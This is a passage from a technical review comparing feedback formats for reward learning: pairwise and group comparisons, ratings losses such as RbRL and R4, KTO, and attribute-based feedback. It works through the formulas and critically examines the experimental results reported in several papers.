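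Unlike the transformer, DPR judges each step in isolation. It drops the Bradley-Terry formula for whole clips because Pang and colleagues think that judging by totals brings in information irrelevant to the individual step. The drawback is that every step of a winning clip counts as good, even the mistakes. A mediocre clip can also win one comparison and lose the next, so its steps would count as both good and bad. A second version addresses this problem by modelling preferred and rejected behaviour separately and comparing the two.

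Pang and colleagues report that their diffusion rewards outperformed two older models, the simple network and the transformer, on the MuJoCo and robot-hand tasks. For those two models, they used the scores that Yuan and colleagues had recorded. These results concern how much a network can learn from a fixed set of choices, and they don't show whether the choices contain anything that the hand-written reward lacks.

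### How much the labels contribute

The workers' instructions for the driving tasks resemble the hand-written reward. For driving on a straight road, they cover most of the points in the eight-term formula, in order of priority: finishing and safety, then large differences in speed, then lane. As with the walker, a reward model trained on these labels largely learns the researchers' own design.

The ranking avoids the difficulty of choosing weights. The formula deducts as many points for about 13 seconds in the wrong lane as for a crash, while under the ranked rules no amount of speed makes up for a crash. The rules for other tasks have no explicit ranking, but most are similarly specific. For three of the five Atari games, the rule is just that the clip with the higher score is better.

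The evaluation also favours the hand-written reward. Yuan and colleagues used that reward to score every policy on the robot tasks and Atari games, so any sensible disagreement with it counts against the crowd labels. They acknowledge this limitation and list better measures of human intent as future work.

Yuan and colleagues report that the Preference Transformer's developers found that human and scripted labels often differed. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a robot arm opening a window, with each clip's return displayed above it. They say that in some comparisons most volunteers chose the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. This evidence is thin because they illustrate one such comparison and don't report how often it happened. But the volunteers could see the returns and were encouraged to use them when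 unsure, which should have made disagreement less likely.

More fundamentally, a good policy doesn't prove that the reward was good. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on three deliberately wrong rewards: zero at every step, a random number at every step, and the true reward negated. On the hopper, the resulting policies often did better than the policy that produced the recordings, and in some cases better than policies trained on the true reward. They found similar effects with several algorithms, including IQL and CQL, on dozens of datasets, many of them from D4RL.

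Li and colleagues attribute this to both the algorithms and the recordings. Offline algorithms can't try out new actions, so they are designed to be pessimistic about anything the recordings don't cover. This pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible, which they call a survival instinct. The recordings are often biased towards success because failed runs end early. In one example, an agent has to reach a key without touching lava, and every recorded run that touches lava stops there. The longest runs are the ones that reach the key, so an agent that only tries to stay within the data heads for the key, whatever the rewards are.

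Li and colleagues recommend routinely training on wrong rewards as a control, to show how much of a score the data alone can produce. Yuan and colleagues didn't include this control. They avoided expert recordings of Atari games, reasoning that good imitation would be enough to score well, but their robot-hand averages include expert recordings. With crowd labels and the simple network, IQL scored 105.7 on expert recordings of the door task, but 5.1 and −0.1 on the other two sets.

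The driving results raise the same doubt. Yuan and colleagues recorded 800 runs from a moderately good driver that succeeded 40 to 80% of the time, and 200 from an expert that succeeded at least 95% of the time. If those rates hold for the recorded runs, between 51 and 84% of them succeeded. The trained policies succeeded between 52 and 85% of the time. A policy that copied the recordings might have done about as well, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test one.

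The survival instinct can't explain all of the results. On the hopper recordings of mixed quality, IQL with the simple network scored about 43 with 100 randomly chosen crowd comparisons and 87 with the full 2,000. The recordings and the algorithm were the same, so the additional labels must have helped. The reward also affected scores on Breakout, where the same recordings produced 3.0, 33.5 and 79.9 under three different rewards. For tasks where the scores barely change from one reward to another, we can't tell from the study how much the labels contributed and how much the data did.

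### Comparing groups instead of pairs

Each comparison of two clips yields only one label, and a task may need thousands. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface designed to get more from each judgment. It arranges clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviours next to each other. The user selects two groups, watches them side by side, removes any clips that don't belong and says which group is better.

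Software converts this verdict into ordinary pairs for the Bradley-Terry model. A group of five clips and a group of three have 15 possible pairs between them, but the software uses only five, enough for every clip to appear at least once. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all possible pairs, the policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning tried both interfaces, spending 21 minutes with each to teach a simulated hopper to move to the right. They gave feedback live, with new clips after every three-minute round. They produced 87% more labelled pairs with groups than with single pairs. With groups, 10.8% of the labels contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for single pairs. The final policies earned an average reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs. Groups gave the better policy for seven of the ten participants,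 but the sample was too small for the difference in reward to be statistically significant.

Kompatscher and colleagues also ran simulations on six tasks with an artificial user. When this user chose which groups to compare, final rewards were 69% higher than with pairs, a statistically significant difference. However, it chose them by their true average returns, which a real person could only estimate by watching the clips.

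The advantage shrank when the researchers gave each method the same number of labelled pairs. Groups that the artificial user chose still did somewhat better than single pairs, though not significantly, and groups that an algorithm chose did significantly worse. Most of the benefit of groups therefore seems to come from producing more labels per minute, and some may come from letting people decide what to compare.

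Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The participant who trained the best policy said that comparing groups took more mental effort and that pairs were quicker to judge. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round and using well-trained annotators. Their participants already worked with reinforcement learning and had 30 minutes of practice, whereas Uni-RLHF's crowd workers had no such background and learned each task from a page of rules and five examples.

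## Ratings: scoring one clip at a time

An annotator comparing two clips of a falling walker can label them equal, but two excellent walks would get the same label. Ratings remove this ambiguity because the annotator can rate both falls as bad. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) make this a main argument for collecting ratings in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They worry that an agent trained on comparisons may learn only mediocre behaviour, because the labels don't show how far its behaviour is from what the user wants.

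Ratings also rank clips that nobody compared directly. If annotators call 50 clips good and 50 bad, their 100 labels imply 2,500 pairs with a known winner, whereas 100 comparisons give only 100. The 2,500 pairs aren't independent evidence, because one wrong rating spoils 50 of them. But ratings put skilled and clumsy walks on the same scale, which comparisons do only if someone compares a skilled walk with a clumsy one.

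The loss determines how much of this reaches the reward model. Researchers have trained on ratings in four main ways, and two of them discard the information that both clips are bad.

### Squared error and ordinal regression

The simplest method treats the labels as numbers, with bad as 0, average as 1 and good as 2, and trains on squared error. This determines the level of the returns, but it assumes that the gap between bad and average equals the gap between average and good, even though the annotator never indicated this.

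Ordinal regression drops that assumption during training. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, use it for chatbot answers with four levels of user satisfaction. At level 1 the user rejects the answer, at 2 the user points out an error, at 3 the user builds on the answer with interest, and at 4 the user is clearly satisfied. The reward model outputs three probabilities: that the level y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Each has its own cross-entropy loss, and training minimises the sum:

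loss = −Σ [ I(y > k) ln P(y > k) + (1 − I(y > k)) ln(1 − P(y > k)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3,

where I(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20, and the label is 3. The loss is −ln 0.95 − ln 0.70 − ln 0.80, or 0.63.

The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, here 2.85, which is the average level under the model's predictions. Adding the probabilities reintroduces equal spacing, because a move from level 1 to level 2 changes the score as much as a move from 3 to 4.

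### Class boundaries

White and colleagues' own method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), divides the range of predicted returns into one band for each rating. Software first rescales the returns so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If R is a clip's rescaled return, and Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the edges of band i, the predicted probability that a person gives rating i is

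P(i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁)).

When R lies inside a band, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so their product is negative. The minus sign then makes the exponent positive and the rating likely. Outside the band, the exponent is negative. The calculation below uses three ratings, boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a return of 0.5 and k = 30.

| Rating | Product of the two brackets | Multiplied by −30 | Exponential | Probability |
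|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.500 × 0.167 = 0.083 | −2.50 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.167 × (−0.167) = −0.028 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 0.93 |
| Good | (−0.167) × (−0.500) = 0.083 | −2.50 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The cross-entropy loss is 0.07 if the annotator rated the clip "average" and 3.4 if the annotator rated it "good". *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes k as confidence in the labels. With k = 1, the same clip would have only a 36% chance of being rated "average", barely more than a random guess.

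In the appendix on Uni-RLHF's training methods, Yuan and colleagues print this formula without the factor −k. Without it, a return in the centre of the "average" band has a 31% probability of being rated "average" and a 35% probability of getting each of the other two ratings, so "average" is the least likely rating. This is presumably a misprint. None of their results depends on it, but anyone implementing the method from that page will need to restore the −k.

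The boundaries between ratings depend on how many clips the annotator gives each rating. If an annotator rates ten clips and calls five bad, three average and two good, software sorts the ten predicted returns and puts the first boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth lowest, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. White and colleagues chose this rule because people differ in how often they use each rating. Under it, a harsh rater gets a wider "bad" band than a lenient one.

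Because RbRL rescales returns, adding the same amount to every clip's return changes none of the probabilities. RbRL therefore learns how good a clip is relative to the others, but not in absolute terms. The absolute level matters when a run can end early, as it does when a hopper falls, because the agent gains by staying upright if every step earns a positive reward and by falling if every step earns a negative one. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses some of the lost information by including the rated clips in policy training as well, on the reasoning that a good policy should move further away from low-rated behaviour than from high-rated behaviour.

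### Ranking one clip from each class

Kharyal and colleagues do away with boundaries. Their method, R4, draws one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the ratings. In their example, three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model's returns give them ranks of 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference:

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.67.

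The model has the best clip right but has swapped the other two. Once training corrects their order, the loss is zero.

A small change in a return usually leaves ordinary ranks unchanged, so they would provide no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, fractional numbers that shift slightly whenever a return does. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

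Kharyal and colleagues prove that RbRL can exclude the true reward, the one the annotator has in mind. Under RbRL, the loss for a class is lowest when all its clips have the same return. With three equal bands, the loss for "average" is lowest at the middle of its band. But real clips in a class differ. Suppose the true rescaled returns of three average clips are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. All three lie in the correct band, but their mean loss is 0.18 with the boundaries and k used above, compared with 0.07 for a reward model that gives all three 0.5. Training therefore favours the wrong model, which erases real differences within the class.

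Training pushes good clips to the top of the scale and bad clips to the bottom, because the best return for the top and bottom classes is at the end of the scale. For example, the probability of "good" is 0.97 at the middle of the top band and 0.999 at its upper edge. The proof allows for this because it lists a band's edges, as well as its midpoint, as possible best returns. Clips in the same class can have different returns under the true reward, so RbRL can exclude the true reward.

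R4 allows clips in the same class to have different returns. If the ratings contain no errors, the network can represent the true reward, and the soft ranks match the ordinary ones, then the rewards with zero loss are exactly those that give every clip a higher return than all clips from lower classes. These include the true reward, but also many others, such as rewards under which good clips score only slightly higher than average ones. As with RbRL, adding a constant to every return doesn't change the loss. R4 uses ratings as an efficient way to collect rankings, and it preserves the judgment that two clips are both bad only if some other clip got a better rating.

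### Scripted tests on the same tasks

White and colleagues first tested RbRL on two simulated robots, with a script giving the ratings live. On a walker, 1,000 ratings in five or six classes led to better policies than 1,000 comparisons. On a four-legged robot, with 2,000 labels, two or three classes beat comparisons, and adding classes made the policy worse. White and colleagues suspect that their evenly spaced rating thresholds didn't suit the four-legged robot.

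Kharyal and colleagues ran a larger live test on six tasks, again with scripted labels. They gave R4, RbRL and three comparison methods (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA) the same number of labels and ran each five times. The table gives the average final return, with the best of the three comparison methods in the last column.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: walk | 737 | 77 | 627 |
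| Walker: stand | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah: run | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped: walk | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped: run | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid: stand | 537 | 5 | 30 |

RbRL clearly outperformed comparisons on the quadruped but did worse than them everywhere else, including on the walker, where White and colleagues had found that RbRL did better. The loss function evidently matters at least as much as the feedback format, since R4 and RbRL both learn from ratings, yet their results differ by a factor of nearly ten on the walker's walking task.

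R4's lead over comparisons is less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. On the walker's walking task, R4 scored 737 and QPA 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. If those describe variation between the five runs, the p-value should be about 0.4, but the paper reports 0.005. R4 also had its own rules for choosing clips and for asking more questions early in training. Kharyal and colleagues tested it without these rules on three tasks and found little difference on two. The comparison methods did no better when they used R4's question schedule.

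The cheetah task is another case where a more accurate reward model didn't produce a better policy. PEBBLE's learned reward scored 0.88 and R4's scored 0.60, on a scale where 1 means ranking runs exactly as the true reward does, but R4's policy earned 748 and PEBBLE's earned 464.

R4 again did better than RbRL offline, on fixed sets of scripted ratings. A robot arm reaching for a target earned −20 with R4 and −39 with RbRL, where closer to zero is better. A running cheetah earned 3,638 with R4 and 1,746 with RbRL. On a balancing task, the final scores were similar, but R4 learned faster. Kharyal and colleagues didn't test any method that learns from comparisons offline, so these results bear only on which loss to use for ratings.

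### What rating demands of people

According to a review cited by Kharyal and colleagues, fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tried on people other than their inventors. Both rating methods were tried on other people, but on a small scale.

White and colleagues recruited 20 people who didn't know the simulated robots. Seven taught a cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim and six taught a hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order, while the agent trained. On average, policies trained from ratings did about as well as those trained from comparisons on the cheetah, and as well or better on the swimmer. Both methods produced a backflip. Results varied widely between people. One participant's ratings left the cheetah with a final reward below −10, while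 most others' ratings got it above 20.

Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and White and colleagues conclude that rating is easier and more efficient. But each comparison covers two clips, so participants judged more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.0). The study also allowed only two ratings, good and bad, so each rating carried at most one bit of information. White and colleagues' complaint that a comparison yields a single bit therefore applies equally to these ratings, which produced more labels per minute only because they were faster to give.

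In questionnaires, participants said comparing was more demanding and discouraging than rating, and felt they had done better with ratings. They liked the two methods equally, though one participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate recorded clips of a robot arm, a hopper or both, and trained reward models on 100 ratings per person for each task. Policies trained with R4 averaged −28 on the arm and 1,410 on the hopper, compared with −45 and 724 for RbRL on the same ratings. Scripted ratings did only slightly better than human ones on the arm. As in Uni-RLHF, the researchers told people what to look for. The hopper scale ran from an immediate fall (worst) through a brief stand and a single hop to several hops in a row (best).

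These participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average excludes the first three participants because the researchers added the questionnaire partway through. The low figure shows that rating is bearable, but it can't show that rating is easier than comparing, because nobody in this study made comparisons. The evidence that rating is easier comes from White and colleagues' 20 participants, who used a two-level scale.

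### How many classes, and whose

More rating levels let a rater express finer differences but make it harder to rate consistently. A member of White's team rated cheetah clips on scales of two to eight levels, with three training runs per scale. Scales of three to seven levels worked better than scales of two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people can attach a clear meaning to each level only when there are few.

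Kharyal and colleagues let participants choose how many rating classes to use and skip any clip they were unsure about. Participants used between 4 and 12 classes, averaging more than six on both tasks. In tests with scripted ratings, RbRL's results depended heavily on the number of classes, while R4's stayed about the same.

When raters choose their own scales, their ratings are hard to combine. A 3 is the top rating on a four-level scale that starts at 0, but a poor one on a twelve-level scale. Kharyal and colleagues warn users of their published ratings not to compare raw values between raters. Both studies avoided the problem by training separate reward models for each person. A crowdsourced project can't do that when each worker labels a small part of the data, so it needs either a common scale with written definitions or a correction for each rater's habits. Comparisons need neither,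 because a harsh rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two clips is better.

R4 tolerated random errors much better than RbRL. In one scripted test, the researchers moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as RbRL with 10% altered. R4's loss is lowest when the ranks match the average rating each clip would get, so errors do little harm as long as better clips still get higher ratings on average.

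### Drifting standards and crowded classes

A rater's standards can also change over time, and the resulting error doesn't average out. Someone who watches a walker learn may rate its first steady steps as good, then rate the same steps as average an hour later. Jeon and colleagues drew on experiments in which people praised or punished a robot according to what they had come to expect of it, which would produce this pattern. During live training, the drift coincides with the agent's progress, so the ratings understate its improvement. Comparisons are less affected because the annotator sees both clips together. White and colleagues list inconsistency and fatigue as open problems but did not measure either.

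Ratings also tend to cluster at one end of the scale. Early in training nearly every clip is bad, and once the agent is competent nearly every clip may be good. If there are two possible ratings and 90% of clips get the same one, each label carries on average at most 0.47 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit for an even split. At the top of the scale, ratings no longer distinguish good behaviour from excellent behaviour, just when the difference matters most. White and colleagues therefore suggest starting with ratings and refining the result with comparisons.

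Bunching is particularly bad for RbRL. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini model, instead of people, rate a robot's behaviour from images. Early on, some training batches contained only clips rated bad, which left no basis for setting the boundaries, and the reward model learned to predict the most common rating for every clip. They fixed this by drawing clips from every class for each batch and giving rare classes more weight. They also replaced cross-entropy with absolute error, which limits the influence of any one wrong label.

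R4 avoids empty classes because each training step uses one clip from every class. But some participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study gave a particular rating to only one clip. That clip then appears in every step, so one careless rating at the end of the scale can count for far more than a rating in the middle.

Kharyal and colleagues address both drifting and bunching by letting the classes change. In the live test with the walking task, the scripted rater began with 16 classes, eight of them for returns below 100, where nearly all early behaviour falls. After the first 40 labels, those eight classes became three. In the human study, people who had already used their lowest rating could add a lower one if they then saw something worse.

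This deals with a scale that no longer has enough levels to separate the clips, but it doesn't detect a rater who keeps the same labels and changes what they mean without saying so. The scripted rater in the live test never did this, because its thresholds came from the true return. The human participants rated a fixed set of clips in about an hour, so their standards had less time to drift than they would in a long training run. Nobody in either study rated the same clips twice to see how far their standards had moved.

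### Ratings inferred from conversations

Chatbot users rarely fill in a rating scale, but their next message often shows what they thought of the answer. Peng and colleagues used these messages to assign WildReward's four rating levels. They had a language model classify each user's reaction in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. In a sample of 10,000 replies, 82% showed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They discarded the unclear cases, looked for indirect signs of approval, and ended up with about 186,000 labelled answers.

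The labels therefore reflect the quirks of users' reactions. Some users complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on those complaints learns to penalise refusals. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the smaller of their two models preferred the proper refusal in 90% of test cases, compared with 29% without it.

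The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, did about as well as reward models trained on comparisons, including some with 70 billion. It scored 69.7% on the hardest part of a test designed to expose a preference for style over substance, compared with 62.8% for the best older model. On the widely used RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, while the best older model scored 95.1%. The base models and training data also differed, so neither gap can be attributed to ratings alone.

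A better argument for ratings is that their scores should be comparable across prompts. Models trained on comparisons learn only which answer to a given prompt is better. Peng and colleagues took 948 answers to different questions and measured how often a randomly chosen answer that users liked outscored one they disliked. WildReward scored the liked answer higher clearly more often than the models trained on comparisons did. But it had an advantage, because the test answers came from the same collection as its training data and were labeled in nearly the same way.

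After a simple rescaling, WildReward's confidence when choosing between two answers differed from its accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for one older model. With the amount of data held constant, models trained on data from ten times as many users also did better.

### One label per answer

The smallest possible rating scale has two levels, which is also what the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chatbots record. The best-known way to train on such labels skips the separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers. DPO takes the reward of an answer to be

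r = ln(probability under the new model / probability under the original model),

and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the two rewards, multiplied by a constant β. Training thus makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

KTO uses the same reward but needs only one answer and a label, desirable or undesirable. In its simplest form, with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the loss is

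1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable answer, and 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable one.

The reference point z measures how far the new model has moved from the original on average. With β = 1 and z = 0, an answer that the new model makes twice as likely as the original did has a loss of 1/3 if it is labeled desirable and 2/3 if undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Although raters label each answer on its own, the training signal is relative to z.

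Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO still matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the desirable answers, which matters if real feedback is as lopsided as Peng and colleagues found. The loss can also weight desirable and undesirable answers differently. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this weighted version to diffusion language models and recommends KTO where feedback is scarce or unbalanced.

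These results are stronger evidence about the loss than about the format. In the main comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues made KTO's labels by splitting preference pairs, labeling the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable. Nobody had judged either answer on its own, and people may rate two answers differently from how they rank them. *Humanline* (2025) splits pairs in the same way to compare the two methods fairly. The experiments show that a language model can learn well without information about which answers were paired, but not that people asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would supply equally useful labels.

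Code allows a cleaner comparison of the two methods, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on any other program. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with KTO and DPO on the same pool of programs, pairing a passing program with a failing one for DPO. KTO scored higher on five of seven measures, but never by more than 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairing seems to add very little when the labels are reliable.

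KTO's loss flattens out when the model strongly disagrees with a label, so such examples have little effect on training. Luu and colleagues' absolute error behaves the same way. This protects against wrong labels, but the model also learns slowly from correct labels it strongly disagrees with. A later method, binary classifier optimization, treats the reward as a prediction of whether the user will approve and trains it with cross-entropy, so those examples still have a large effect. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that this method's loss can never be lower than DPO's, so reducing it also limits how badly the model can do on comparisons that nobody made.

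## Attributes: comparing walking robots on five qualities

A rating or an ordinary comparison combines everything the annotator noticed into one judgment. If one robot is fast but hunched and another is slow but upright, the annotator has to decide which quality matters more, and the label doesn't record why. Attribute feedback leaves that decision to whoever later uses the labels.

Yuan and colleagues collected attribute feedback on a simulated two-legged robot similar to Walker2d. Annotators watched 4,000 pairs of four-second clips and compared the two clips in each pair on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and humanness, with ties allowed. This produced 20,000 judgments, ten times as many as for a typical task with ordinary comparisons.

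*AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) had collected similar labels for the same five attributes and checked their quality. Three annotators judged the same 100 pairs, and a network learned to predict the labels after training on either 3,200 or 800 pairs.

| Attribute | The clip that shows more of it | All three annotators agreed | Agreed, leaving out ties | Network's accuracy, 3,200 pairs | Network's accuracy, 800 pairs |
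|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Robot gets further to the right | 84% | 99% | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Stride | Feet are further apart at their widest | 81% | 93% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Leg preference | Left leg drags the right one along | 79% | 97% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Torso height | Torso is higher on average | 77% | 91% | 92.7% | 91.4% |
| Humanness | Robot moves more like a person | 72% | 86% | 87.6% | 79.3% |

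Annotators disagreed mostly about whether to call a pair equal. For four of the five attributes, 800 pairs worked about as well as 3,200, so about a quarter of the labelling would have been enough. Humanness needed the extra data and had the lowest agreement. It is also the only attribute that a script can't compute from the simulator.

The attributes overlap because annotators had to mark a robot down on both stride and humanness if it fell or shook.

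### From five answers to one reward

The network that scores each clip's attributes trains with the Bradley-Terry loss, added up over all five. Its raw scores have no fixed range, so software rescales them using the lowest and highest scores in the dataset:

strength = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The clip that scores lowest on speed gets a strength of 0, and the highest gets 1. Software then labels the clip closer to the user's target, by straight-line distance, as preferred. The table shows this for only speed and torso height, with clip A at (0.9, 0.3) and clip B at (0.6, 0.8).

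| Target | Distance from A | Distance from B | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5), fast | √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22 | √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.50 | A |
| (0.5, 0.9), upright | √(0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.72 | √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 | B |

The annotators said only that A was faster and B was taller, and their labels support both preferences.

The reward model then trains on preferences computed this way. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022), which introduced the method, generates them by drawing three clips at random, using the strengths of one as the target and comparing the other two. A thousand clips give almost 500 million combinations without further human work. But the computed preferences add no new information about what people see, and they inherit any error in the strengths.

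### What the distance assumes

The distance gives every attribute equal weight. Suppose a user cares only about speed, sets it to 1.0 and leaves the other four targets at 0.5. A clip at full speed that misses each of the other targets by 0.3 is at a distance of 0.6. A clip with a speed of 0.5 that hits the other four exactly is at a distance of 0.5, so it counts as the closer match despite being slower. Yuan and colleagues' method gives users no way to mark an attribute as unimportant, since a target of 0.5 means a middling value.

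Dong and colleagues have the user also supply a mask, a list of ones and zeros that removes unwanted attributes from the distance. With a mask that keeps only speed, the fast clip has distance 0 and wins the comparison. The mask can only keep or remove an attribute, so a user still can't say that speed matters twice as much as posture.

The strengths also depend on the dataset. If raw speed scores run from −2 to 6, a clip that scores 4 has a strength of 0.75. Adding one faster recording that scores 10 lowers the same clip's strength to 0.5. Reusing an old target with a new dataset may therefore produce different behaviour.

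Rescaling also stretches every attribute to the same range, however little it varies. If all the recorded torso heights were within two centimetres of each other, those two centimetres would count as much as the difference between standing still and sprinting. Leg preference has a further problem because the ideal is usually an even gait, which lies between the extremes. An even gait has a strength of 0.5 only if the worst limps on each side are equally extreme. If scores run from −2 to 6 and an even gait scores 0, its strength is 0.25, and a target of 0.5 corresponds to a limp.

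### Changing the target during a run

Yuan and colleagues trained a TD3BC policy that, like the reward model, takes the target as an input. They tested it on three targets, each combining maximum humanness and an even gait with the maximum of one other quality: speed, stride or torso height. This single policy improved on all three targets during training.

They then ran the policy for 1,000 steps and changed the target speed and height every 200 steps. The target speeds were 0.1, 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0, and the target heights were 1.0, 0.6, 1.0, 0.1 and 1.0. The paper's curves show the robot following these targets without retraining, but the paper doesn't quantify the error.

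Humanness has no true value to plot, so five people watched three clips, made with humanness targets of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, without knowing which was which. All five picked the 1.0 clip as the most human-like, and four picked the 0.1 clip as the least. This is encouraging, but everyone judged the same three clips, and a random guess would order them correctly one time in six.

Dong and colleagues ran a much larger test of almost the same method, a TD3BC policy with a target-conditioned reward. They recruited 424 people to sort sets of three videos by the strength of one attribute. For the walker, people recovered the intended order 59% of the time overall and 64% for humanness. The policy responds to its target, but less reliably than the five-person test suggests.

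The larger test also included a policy that imitated recorded behaviour with matching strengths and used no reward. People sorted its walker videos correctly 5% of the time. Scores can fall below chance because people could answer "none" when they saw no clear difference. The learned reward therefore helped on the walker, beyond what the labelled recordings provided. It also helped on a hopper, where the reward-trained policy scored 16% and imitation scored 0%, but not on a humanoid robot, where the reward-trained policy scored 0% and imitation scored 22%.

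### Turning behaviour up or down

Guan and colleagues developed the method for people who know how they want a robot to change but can't write a reward formula. One of their examples is a household robot that should walk more softly and take smaller steps at night. The robot's builders collect the attribute labels once. Each user then watches the robot and asks for more or less of an attribute.

Software uses these requests to run a binary search. It first shows behaviour halfway between the lowest and highest strengths in the dataset. If the user asks for softer steps, it discards the lower half of the range and tries the midpoint of the upper half.

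Guan and colleagues tested this on a walker, a robot arm, a car changing lanes and a snake, using scripts to simulate both the builders and the users. For each, they drew 20 target behaviours that were not in the data. On the walker, the search reached every target after an average of 3.75 requests, while learning a new reward from ordinary comparisons took 84.6. On the snake, which had three attributes, the search reached 17 of the 20 targets, while learning from ordinary comparisons reached one.

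These counts leave out the work of building the method, which needed about 200 clips ranked on each attribute. If people had to produce a full ranking through pairwise comparisons, 200 clips would take at least 1,250 judgments per attribute, or 2,500 for the walker's two attributes. Each user saves about 81 judgments, so it would take roughly 30 users to make up for that work. The method would therefore save a lot of work overall for a company with thousands of customers, but not for a researcher who wants one good policy.

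Users can also request only the attributes that the builders labeled. Guan and colleagues' walker has an attribute for softness, but Yuan and colleagues' doesn't, so users can't ask it to step softly unless someone collects new labels and trains a new reward model. Guan and colleagues also tried to find attributes automatically by running a network on unlabeled clips. The network grouped clips that looked alike but didn't put them in any meaningful order.

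A second version handles one attribute at a time, so it doesn't need a fixed list of attributes. It learns what counts as a small change from the current behaviour, but builders must supply carefully matched pairs of clips that differ only by such a change. It also succeeded less often, reaching 11 of the snake's 20 targets.

Both versions had trouble near the extremes. In one run, the target for step size rose from 18.51 to 18.62 on the raw scale, but the walker's steps didn't get longer and the search stopped making progress. Guan and colleagues checked the two networks separately and found that the strength scores were accurate even at the extremes, so they attribute the problem to the reward model. It has to learn a different ordering of clips for every possible target, while the strength network needs only one per attribute.

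### Planning without a reward model

Dong and colleagues' results support this diagnosis. AlignDiff keeps the strength network but drops the reward model. A diffusion model, trained on recordings labelled with attribute strengths, generates several short plans from the robot's current state. The strength network scores them, and the robot takes the first action of the plan whose scores are closest to the target, then repeats the process.

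People sorted AlignDiff's walker videos correctly 94% of the time, compared with 59% for the policy trained on a reward. Both methods used the same strength network, so the labels held enough information for much better control than the reward-trained policy achieved. The reward-based method lost that information either in the reward model or in the policy. Planning is slow, however. AlignDiff took 0.29 seconds to choose each action, though halving the number of denoising steps cut this to 0.15 seconds with little loss of accuracy.

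Behaviours were also easier to tell apart when people, rather than a script, supplied the labels. When a script labelled the walker's measurable attributes from the simulator, people sorted the resulting videos correctly only 70% of the time. A script can detect differences in speed or height that no viewer would notice, which may explain the lower accuracy.

### Learning the weights for images and videos

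Generated pictures can also combine good and bad qualities, such as beautiful lighting and a malformed hand. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits visual quality into 18 aspects for images and 20 for videos, and learns how much weight to give each aspect from people's overall preferences.

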